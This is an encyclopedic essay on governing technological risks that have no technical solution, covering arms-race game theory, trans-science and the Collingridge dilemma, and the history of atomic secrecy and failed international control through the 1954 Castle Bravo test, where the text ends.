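# Governing Technological Risks That Have No Known Technical Solution: Public Deliberation and the Precedents of Nuclear Weapons and Biological Research

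## What it means for a risk to have no technical solution

A risk has no technical solution when science and engineering alone cannot remove it, or when nobody yet knows how they could. To reduce such a risk, people have to change their rules and conduct, including which weapons states build, which experiments laboratories run, what scientists publish, and who may inspect whom. Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. Some research on viruses and bacteria raises the same difficulty, and so does advanced artificial intelligence. In each field, scientists, governments, and occasionally ordinary citizens have had to debate what to permit while the danger remained.

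The idea is usually traced to an article on the nuclear arms race, *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*. Writing in *Scientific American*, Wiesner and York (1964) argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were both growing stronger and less safe, and that no invention would get them out of this situation. Jerome Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser. Herbert York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and later ran research and engineering at the Pentagon.

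### More weapons, less security

A treaty of 1963 had stopped American and Soviet nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and critics feared that American weapons would suffer for it. Wiesner and York therefore asked what more testing could buy, beginning with bigger bombs. The chance of destroying a "soft" target such as a city is roughly

P = 1 − (1 − r)^N

where r is the reliability of each missile and N the number fired. If r is 0.7, to take an invented figure, one missile has a 70 per cent chance of success and two have 91 per cent. The power of the warhead does not appear in the formula, because any thermonuclear warhead that arrives will destroy a city. Against a "hard" target such as a buried missile silo, power does matter, but the radius of blast damage grows only as the cube root of the yield. A bomb eight times as powerful merely doubles the radius. Money spent on accuracy,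 reliability or numbers achieves more, and none of those needs a nuclear test.

Better defences looked no more promising. In the Battle of Britain the defenders won by shooting down about 10 per cent of the attacking force, because at that rate a German bomber and its crew delivered an average of only ten loads of high explosive before they were lost. A single thermonuclear missile can destroy its target, so an attacker who can send ten at every important target succeeds even if the defence stops 90 per cent of them. The attacker also chooses when to strike, so the defender must stay ready for years. Worst of all, the defender's engineers cannot start work until they know something about the weapon they have to stop.

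Two expensive American projects supported this point. In the early 1950s the United States began surrounding North America with detectors and computers that would direct interceptors against Soviet bombers. This system, called Sage, would in principle have worked quite well against the attack its planners expected. But by the early 1960s the Soviet Union also had missiles, which could destroy Sage's few vital centres and let the bombers through. To counter missiles, the Pentagon planned Nike-Zeus, which would fire nuclear-armed interceptors at warheads approaching 50 to 70 of the largest cities. Missile designers responded with decoys and with rockets that carried several warheads, and the Pentagon dropped Nike-Zeus. The two men observed that research on defence was the surest way to get someone to invent the means of defeating it.

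They were equally critical of shelters. Fallout shelters do not protect against blast or fire, and the other side's military planners would have to treat a large shelter programme as preparation for a first strike. Blast shelters would come next, followed by shelters in which people lived and worked.

The previous fifteen years had followed the same pattern. A Soviet attack could have caused millions of American casualties in the early 1950s, tens of millions in the later 1950s, and about 100 million by 1964, although American military power had grown throughout. The Soviet position was worse. Wiesner and York wrote that it was their "considered professional judgment" that "this dilemma has no technical solution", and that looking for one in science and technology alone would make matters worse. They thought a solution might exist elsewhere, beginning with a complete test ban and accompanying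 inspections.

This was, as they said, a judgement and not a proof, and readers had to trust the assurance that secret information would not have changed it. Wiesner was also campaigning for President Johnson, whose opponent, Barry Goldwater, was attacking the administration for failing to develop new weapons. However, little in the reasoning depends on American politics, and *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* includes the remark that a Soviet military technologist could have written an almost identical paper. It is safer to read the conclusion narrowly, as a claim that engineers could not protect the population. They did know how to protect missiles, by hardening them, hiding them or building more of them, so that a country could always strike back.

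### Hardin's definition and the logic of arming

Four years later, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) borrowed the phrase and made it a general category in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. He defined a technical solution as one that "requires a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences" and requires little or no change in values or morality. His example of a problem with no such solution was how to win at tick-tack-toe against an opponent who understands the game perfectly. A player can hit the opponent over the head or refuse to play, but both abandon the game.

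Hardin's main example was a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the loss from overgrazing, because all the herdsmen share it. So each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin applied this reasoning to population growth and denied that families have a right to decide their own size. One can reject that conclusion and still accept his category of problems with no technical solution.

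The same logic applies to two rival states, and game theorists usually present it as a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. The first number in each pair is country A's result, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by arming. The same reasoning applies to B, so both arm and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

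Now suppose that engineers invent a more powerful weapon. A country that arms alone gets 5 and its unarmed rival gets 0. If both arm, each gets only 1, because they threaten each other with greater destruction. The payoffs keep the same order, so each country still does better by arming, whether its rival is unarmed (5 against 3) or armed (1 against 0). Both therefore arm, and they end up worse off than before the invention.

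A rule can make restraint the better choice without any change to the weapons. Suppose, in the first table, that inspectors reliably catch a country that arms and the penalty is 2 points. The payoff for arming then falls from 4 to 2 if the rival holds back, and from 2 to 0 if the rival arms. Restraint still yields 3 and 1, so it is better in both cases.

The table leaves open the possibility that technology could help. A defence good enough to make an unarmed country safe from an armed one would raise that country's value in the table from 1 to more than 2, and the dilemma would no longer hold. Wiesner and York's conclusion therefore depends on their discussion of Sage and decoys. They added that an airtight defence held by only one power would itself be dangerous, since it would leave the other open to an attack it could not answer.

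The prisoner's dilemma may also not be the right model for the arms race. In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, Plous (1993) accepted that Soviet and American preferences resembled one through much of the Cold War, but suggested a "perceptual dilemma" as an alternative, in which the two sides hold different and mistaken views of the payoffs. If that is right, better information about the rival's aims might achieve some of what penalties achieve in the table. In *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps*, Costanza (1984) treated the arms race as one of many situations in which people act against their own interest through steps that each look rational. One of his models was the dollar auction, a laboratory game in which the two highest bidders for a dollar both have to pay, so each keeps bidding to avoid losing what they have already bid. Better missiles are no more of a solution under either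 account than under the prisoner's dilemma.

### Three meanings of the phrase

People who say a problem has no technical solution may mean any of three things, and they can easily shift from one meaning to another.

They may mean that the problem is a conflict of interests, in which an opponent who also has laboratories will answer each new device with another. More research of the same kind cannot settle such a conflict, just as practice cannot make anyone win at tick-tack-toe against a competent opponent.

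People who say a risk has no technical solution may mean only that nobody has found one yet. A disease without a vaccine is one example, and many researchers would say the same of AI alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Research may succeed in these cases, and society has to decide what to allow in the meantime.

Or they may mean that somebody has proposed a remedy, perhaps a good one, but no feasible test can show that it is adequate. The designers of a nuclear reactor can add safety systems until they are confident in them, but no feasible test could show that a catastrophe will happen less than once in ten million years of operation.

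A single project can have all three problems. Nike-Zeus faced an adversary, its designers had no known way of telling warheads from the best decoys, and nobody could have staged a full-scale nuclear attack to test it.

### Questions that science can ask and cannot answer

In his 1972 paper *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

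His first example was radiation. In mice, a dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that regulators then accepted for the public, should raise the rate by half a per cent. Checking this directly would take about 8 billion mice at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and 195 million even at 60 per cent. No finite experiment can prove that something is harmless, so even an experiment that found no effect would show only that the effect was probably small.

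Catastrophic reactor accidents pose the same problem. Engineers estimate their probability by tracing every chain of component failures they can think of, and arrive at figures such as one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such figures because nobody can show that the engineers have thought of every chain. Testing the figures by experience is also impractical. At the estimated rate, a thousand reactors running for ten thousand years would produce, on average, one accident.

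Weinberg stretched the term "trans-science" too far by also applying it to predictions about individuals, such as what the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would do in the Cuban missile crisis, and to choices about which science is most worth doing. In a letter to the same journal, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, Harvey Brooks proposed separating questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer in its present state. The distinction is useful because a new method might make Weinberg's radiation experiment possible without 8 billion mice, but no method will determine how much risk a country should accept for a given amount of electricity.

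Weinberg concluded that scientists should settle the questions science can answer through their usual mutual criticism. For questions it cannot answer, he favoured formal hearings in which opposing experts face cross-examination, as in American reactor licensing. He left choices between values to politics. Scientists, in his view, had a special duty to say which questions science cannot answer, and he thought both sides in the dispute over low-level radiation had failed to do so.

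Weinberg recognised the drawbacks of public involvement. Public discussion can make an unlikely accident seem likely, and American reactors had accumulated one safety system after another. But he thought the result was an advantage. Soviet engineers, who faced no such debate, had until recently built pressurised-water reactors without containment shells, on the ground that an accident serious enough to need one was not credible. The two countries differed in many other ways, and Weinberg himself mentioned an influential American expert committee as another possible cause of the difference. Still, his view carries some weight because he had strong professional reasons to find the public a nuisance.

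### The case for technological fixes

Six years earlier, in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) had argued that technology can get around some social problems, or at least make them easier to deal with, and had urged the American government to put its laboratories to work on them. He pointed out that solving a social problem means persuading many people to behave differently, which is slow and often fails. A "technological fix" does not try to change their motives. Safer cars reduce deaths even if people go on driving drunk. An intrauterine device requires only one decision by the user, while the contraceptive pill requires one every day.

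Weinberg's boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he suggested was the nearest thing anyone had found to a quick fix for war, because it made peace the only rational choice without making anybody kinder. In the terms of the table above, his claim is that the bomb changed the payoff from fighting; it did not change the incentive to arm. He conceded that the resulting peace was fragile and proposed to steady it with civil defence.

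Weinberg thought the main danger was an irresponsible leader, whom good shelters would help to deter, while Wiesner and York thought it was the ordinary, responsible planner, who has to assume the worst about a rival's shelters. Their argument is stronger because they considered how an opponent would respond to shelters, and Weinberg's article does not.

He admitted that such fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. He agreed in the end that technology would never replace social engineering, but thought it could widen the options and buy time. The historian Sean Johnston, in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (2018), nonetheless reads him as hinting that engineers might one day replace social scientists and perhaps even lawmakers.

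In 2008, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson published three rules in *Nature* for when technological fixes succeed. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarised them. The technology must embody most of the cause-and-effect relation between problem and solution, people must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial measures, and research should be improving an existing standard technical core. Vaccines meet all three rules, so they work even in a badly run health system. The teaching of reading does not meet the rules, and a century of research has produced no method that is clearly better than the rest.

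Missile defence in 1964 does badly by these rules. Half of the cause-and-effect relation depended on an adversary's decisions, and there was no agreed way to measure success short of war. Some attempts to make a dangerous technology safer can still meet the rules, though, and a problem no longer counts as lacking a technical solution once someone finds a remedy. Weinberg gave an example from his own field. Americans had argued for years over whether 170 millirems a year was a safe limit for people living near a nuclear plant. Engineers then learned to build reactors that released a hundredth as much or less, and regulators began lowering the limit to match. The original question was still unanswered, but it no longer mattered very much.

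Traffic runs the other way too. Sage was a fair solution to the problem of bombers until the missiles came.

### When to decide

If a risk has to be controlled by rules because no device can remove it, somebody must decide when to make those rules. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that there is no good time. Early in a technology's life people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge gave the example of the car, which would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen smog. By the time the smog was obvious, whole economies depended on cars.

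He had little faith in better forecasting. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply, and to keep several technical options open rather than depend on one.

The philosopher Marvin Croy objected in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) that keeping a decision correctable costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, no one could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. If ignorance were complete, there would be no reason to prefer the correctable path to any other. Croy thought that people can predict some of the effects of most technologies and should find out how much they can predict.

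*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, tests the Collingridge dilemma against about forty years of experience and finds the tension real but often manageable. Regulators have done well where a new technology does harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, and where operators build precaution into equipment and routine, as in aviation. Nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the worst case, did far less harm than people expected. Risks that arise from scientific research, before any product reaches the market, have also been easier to handle. The hard cases are newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people and governments react, and technologies whose capabilities are broad and poorly defined.

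When a danger could not be reversed, Collingridge's advice favours delay, because a decision to wait can usually be corrected, while a decision to go ahead may be impossible to correct. As Croy's point implies, this applies only to those who already have some evidence that the harm would be irreversible.

### Rules, and who argues over them

The dispute over nuclear testing involved several of the ideas that such decisions depend on. A dual-use technology is knowledge, material or equipment that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Supporters of underground tests hoped to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, but such explosions also teach their makers about weapons. A technology's distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its peaceful use from its military one.

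Wiesner and York answered that the world could forgo peaceful explosions for a time if that helped to end the arms race. A moratorium is an agreed temporary halt to a line of work, usually with conditions for resuming. Containment, by contrast, lets work continue while physical or biological barriers keep a dangerous agent inside the laboratory. Verification means checking that the parties keep an agreement, by inspection, monitoring or measurement. In the illustrative table, reliable detection made the penalty for arming effective.

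They also worried about a bomb that would need no fission trigger. They warned that if it proved easy to make, even the smallest and poorest states could acquire thermonuclear weapons, so the United States should be the last country to encourage its development. The worry resembles what writers on risk now call an information hazard, a risk that arises because true information spreads to people who could do harm with it. Such hazards make open debate harder, since explaining the danger in full may help to create it.

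Deliberation means giving and weighing reasons together before a decision, and different groups can do it. Experts may deliberate among themselves, in advisory committees or scientific meetings. They know the subject, but their careers may depend on the answer. Legislators can make law and can be voted out, but they bargain as well as reason. Open public debate, in hearings, newspapers and town meetings, admits anyone who cares to take part, but it tends to attract people who already feel strongly.

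A citizens' assembly tries to avoid that last bias by choosing its members by lot, so that together they resemble the population. They hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations, which a government need not follow. None of these bodies can bind a foreign state by itself, so where the danger comes from rivalry between countries, their conclusions still have to be negotiated with the other side.

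## The atomic bomb: scientists' secrecy and the failed plan for international control, 1939 to 1946

Long before Wiesner and York wrote about the nuclear arms race, some of the physicists whose work led to the atomic bomb predicted one and tried to prevent it. At first they tried to keep the science secret. When the bomb was nearly ready, several of them instead asked governments to share control of it.

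### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more. He patented the idea the next year and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to one another. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists thought a chain reaction unworkable, suspected Szilard of wanting to profit from the patent, and found scientific secrecy alien.

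Early in 1939 physicists learned that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus. If each fission released enough new neutrons, Szilard's chain reaction would work. If each fission causes k others on average, the nth generation contains k^n fissions. With k equal to 2, the eightieth generation would split about 1.2 × 10^24 nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. With k below 1, the reaction would die out. The dangerous facts were therefore how many neutrons a fission releases and how many of them are lost without causing another fission.

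Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep such results quiet. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent, and their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Szilard and Fermi both thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely result and Szilard by assuming that the danger was real and taking precautions. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that people arguing about the safety of AI still talk past each other in the same way.

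In March the Columbia physicists found that a fission releases about two neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, asked Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait.

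On 31 March Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris, where Frédéric Joliot led a rival team. Physicists would go on sending papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, went along with the attempt, though he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

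Joliot refused. His team had already published its finding that fission releases neutrons, and an American news release had wrongly credited the Carnegie group with seeing this first. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and as far as he knew only two Central European refugees were behind the plan. He also needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. Much like a country in the prisoner's dilemma, he stood to lose by keeping quiet if any other laboratory published. Szilard could offer him credit for his discoveries but could not guarantee that everyone else would comply.

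On 22 April *Nature* printed the French team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. With 2.5 neutrons per fission, at least 40 per cent of them have to cause another fission to sustain the reaction, but with 3.5 only 29 per cent do. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research, and the French paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union. The Columbia group gave up on secrecy and published too.

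### What the silence hid and what it gave away

French, German and British physicists stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but the Americans kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard withheld a paper containing his calculations for a nuclear reactor. He also used it to put pressure on Washington, and Albert Einstein let officials there know that the paper would appear unless the government took an interest. That spring Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which determines whether graphite can slow the neutrons in a reactor without stopping the reaction. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he agreed after George Pegram, the head of the department, made the same request.

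In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, itself capable of fission. This was plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb. But in June, two Berkeley physicists who had missed the connection with fission described the first step of the process in print, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested.

By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was organising a committee to vet American papers. Journal editors sent it any doubtful papers, and the members told them what to withhold. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so the authors would not lose credit. The arrangement was entirely voluntary, and the official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes it as very successful.

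The withheld papers may have mattered a good deal. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they relied on heavy water, which was scarce and vulnerable to Allied sabotage. Fermi's figure might have corrected them. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published accurate graphite measurements in a prominent journal, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Soviet scientists themselves overlooked the Berkeley paper for three years, until their spies drew attention to plutonium.

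Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that he probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell so far behind for unrelated reasons. That seems a fair assessment of the war with Germany, but it does not cover the Soviet Union, where physicists noticed that the names of prominent American colleagues had disappeared from the journals and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

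Soviet agents supplied much of the rest. By one Soviet estimate they obtained about 10,000 typewritten pages, and Ord reports that this is often thought to have saved the Soviet programme one or two years. The American government itself then revealed the most valuable fact, that a bomb would work, when it bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Until then, any country that started a bomb programme risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. The Soviet Union immediately expanded its effort after Hiroshima.

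### The few who debated the bomb

Szilard had wanted secrecy among scientists to keep an atomic weapon from Hitler. Once the government took over, secrecy also kept the scientists out of decisions. In the autumn of 1941 President Roosevelt agreed to confine discussion of general policy to six people: himself, the Vice-President, the Secretary of War, the Army Chief of Staff, and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Bush then told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. The American programme, which became known as the Manhattan Project, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, few of whom knew what they were making. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became President in April 1945.

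Bohr tried to get round these limits. In 1944 he urged Winston Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on controlling it. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that he mainly left the President wondering whether he was a security risk. Their account fits better with the note Roosevelt and Churchill signed in September 1944, which rejected the idea and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

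The fullest warning came from a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard. In June 1945, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) told the War Department that scientists had often found protection against the weapons their work made possible, but could not promise any against this one. It said that protection could come only from the political organisation of the world. Wiesner and York reached much the same conclusion 19 years later, drawing on the evidence of an actual arms race.

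Franck's committee considered how the United States might stay safe without an agreement. It concluded that secrecy would protect the country for a few years at most, because foreign physicists already knew the basic facts. The United States could not count on monopolizing the world's uranium either. A larger stockpile would not prevent a surprise attack, which the United States had more reason to fear than most countries because so much of its population and industry was in a few cities. The committee expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first use of the bomb, and thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

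The Franck Report therefore argued that how the world first learned of the bomb would affect the chances of an agreement on international control. Other countries would hardly trust a government that had prepared such a weapon in secret and used it without notice. The report proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited area instead. The United States might still use the bomb on Japan afterwards, if the other Allied nations and the American public approved. In the preamble, the scientists disclaimed any authority on national or international policy.

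Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. According to the Nuclear Museum, one of Stimson's aides lied to Franck to put him off. That month four scientists who advised the government, Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, looked for a harmless demonstration that would persuade Japan to surrender, and reluctantly reported that they could not find one. A test bomb might fail, and there were very few bombs to spare. On 17 July Szilard and 69 others from the project signed a petition, which never reached Truman, asking him not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the terms of surrender and refused them.

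Not all the scientists agreed with Szilard. Teller suggested that using the bomb in war might show people how terrible it was and so make peace more likely, while most of his colleagues feared that it would set a precedent. Ord thinks both effects are real and does not know which is stronger. Soviet spies had also been reporting on the project for years, which Franck's committee could not have known, so a demonstration would have come too late to convince Stalin that his allies had been open with him.

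### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan: ownership instead of inspection

After Hiroshima, anyone could join the argument about the bomb. In December 1945 Stalin agreed that the United Nations should create a commission on atomic energy, and the State Department needed a proposal for it. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee on the subject, together with David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. They relied on a small board of consultants that included Oppenheimer, who taught the others the physics and drafted most of the report, which was ready in March 1946.

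The consultants rejected the obvious scheme, in which nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check, because the same mines, plants and reactors can serve power stations and weapons. Inspectors would have to watch lawful factories worldwide for small diversions of material and guess what each government meant to do with its product. Governments would go on competing in a lawful industry that brought them close to a bomb, and each would fear that a rival might suddenly build one. The consultants also doubted that able scientists would want to spend their careers as inspectors.

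The consultants therefore proposed to ban nations from three activities they classed as dangerous: supplying uranium and thorium, turning them into plutonium or concentrated uranium-235 in quantity, and making weapons from the result. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own and run the mines, refineries and production plants. Peaceful and military uses of the technology were hard to tell apart, so the ban covered both. An inspector who found a secret national plant would not have to work out its purpose, because its existence would be the violation.

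Nations could still use radioactive materials in medicine and research, and could run power stations under the Authority's licence and inspection. The Authority would do its own research, including on weapons, so that its staff would recognise a new route to a bomb. It would spread its plants among many countries in a "strategic balance", so that no government would have a monopoly if the arrangement broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory. The United States would hand over its knowledge, factories and bombs in stages, and would continue its own programme until the Authority existed.

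This was the most thorough proposal of the period. It was also partly a technological fix of the kind that Weinberg later recommended. To let nations have power stations, the consultants relied on "denaturing" the fuel by mixing in another isotope that would spoil it as an explosive and could not be removed chemically. They conceded that a country with enough skill could undo the process. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, and a number of scientists soon criticised the idea, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that it has not worked out since. Without denaturing, a national power station was much less safe than the plan assumed. The consultants also left open whether the Authority would destroy the existing American bombs or keep them.

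### Baruch, Gromyko and the deadlock

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American case. Baruch knew little about atomic energy and did not intend to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. On 14 June 1946 he told the delegates to the UN commission that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own plan.

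| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous plants** | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority controls the most dangerous; private firms keep mining and refining | Nations keep them, but may not make weapons |
| **First steps** | Set up the Authority, then transfer plants and knowledge in stages | Survey uranium resources, including Soviet ones | Ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months |
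| **Penalties** | Not specified | Swift and sure punishment, possibly atomic attack | Each country's own laws |
| **Security Council veto** | Left open | Abolished in atomic matters | Kept |

Much of the public argument concerned the veto, by which any permanent member of the Security Council can block action. Baruch objected that a guilty power could use it to escape punishment. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all thought the issue did not matter, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, and no vote in the Security Council would prevent them. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital, which made it hard for him to give way.

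The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would begin by revealing its uranium resources, while the United States gave up little and could stop the process once it had the information. Wallace said that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Gromyko's plan had the reverse defect, since the United States would destroy its bombs at the start with little means of discovering whether the Soviet Union was building some.

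A more balanced timetable would have helped, but verification was also a problem. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have opened much of the Soviet Union to foreigners, who might learn about its defences and weaknesses as well as its uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any system could have given the Americans enough information without Stalin seeing it as a threat to the survival of his state. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which ended the plan because no scheme could work without Soviet consent.

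### The campaign for civilian control

Americans were meanwhile arguing about who should control atomic energy at home. In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which the army supported and which would have given soldiers a large role. Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported it, but most of the younger atomic scientists did not. About thirty of them went to Washington that autumn to lobby, and they gave interviews, radio talks and public speeches. The scientists' movement also founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn of the bomb's effects.

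The scientists spent much of their time attacking the belief that there was a single "atomic secret", with limited success. They explained that the basic science was already public, and that a country needed money, industry and trained people to build a bomb. In surveys of September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret, although 90 per cent thought that the United States could not keep it for long. A month later, 67 per cent wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but 17 per cent favoured control through the UN Security Council, so most people seemed to want an agreement without the institution that might enforce it.

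In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had been operating in Canada and the United States. Groves may have been the source of the reports. Support for military control rose, while support for international cooperation fell. Some scientists grew more cautious as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge, where the project had produced its uranium-235.

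The scientists got much of what they wanted on civilian control. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, put the programme under a commission of five civilians. But the Act also imposed strict secrecy. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all information on making atomic weapons, producing their explosive material or using that material for power, unless the commission chose to release it. Anyone who passed on such data in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also banned exchanging information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. The ban covered even Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb.

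American scientists won civilian control at home, but the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, judged that in 1946 they put far more energy and thought into that campaign than into examining plans for international control. As a result, they gave the Acheson–Lilienthal plan less scrutiny than it needed, and Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared.

### Why international control failed

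One explanation for the failure is the American terms. Baruch and his associates were content without a deal, since they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. But fairer terms would probably have failed too. Stalin was committed to building a bomb from August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Historians believe he too was negotiating for propaganda, and perhaps to learn about the American programme. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

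Mistrust also played a part, as the American and Soviet governments quarrelled over Poland, Germany, Iran and Turkey. It is hard to say how much of this mistrust the bomb itself caused. Historians disagree about how far the discovery of Soviet espionage changed American policy, although it clearly changed public opinion. Espionage also weakened the American bargaining position, because the Soviet Union was already getting through spying some of the knowledge that the United States hoped to trade.

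The best evidence that secrecy did harm concerns Groves, who usually said after the war that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. Bush and Conant had told Stimson in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves based his estimate partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he could not discuss, and few people could challenge him because he seemed to know so much more than they did. Comparing the cost of a bomb project with the size of the Soviet economy would have been a useful check. Soviet national income in 1946 was about 14 times the entire cost of the Manhattan Project, according to a rough calculation that Zaidi and Dafoe cite. American military planners were also badly informed about their own arsenal. In January 1946 they assumed they would have 196 bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

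Secrecy therefore helps to explain why American leaders felt so little need to compromise. They expected the bomb to give them an advantage for two decades, so an agreement looked like a poor exchange. Secrecy does not explain Stalin's position, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better-informed policy would probably not have saved international control, because other causes were enough to make it fail. They acknowledge that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Still, the evidence on Stalin is strong enough to make their conclusion the most plausible one for 1946.

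The chances of international control may have been better in 1944, before any government had a bomb to protect. Ord argues that, in hindsight, Bohr's proposal to share atomic secrets with the Soviets would have given away little, because Soviet spies already had access to them. Roosevelt and Churchill did not know that, and Ord leaves open whether the proposal was worth the risk given what they did know.

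The two countries had fewer than 20 atomic bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. By then their diplomats had turned to a more modest aim, an agreement to stop testing them.

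## The nuclear test ban and the non-proliferation treaty

A test ban required much less of governments than the 1946 plans did. A country that stopped testing would keep its bombs, mines and factories, and its rivals could detect most violations from outside its borders. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt to testing in 1954, a few weeks after an American test went badly wrong.

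### Fallout, teeth and protest

On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons but got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reproduces a military analysis according to which fallout, the radioactive debris of the explosion, made some 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life. The fallout reached Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One crew member died that September. More than 30 million Japanese signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

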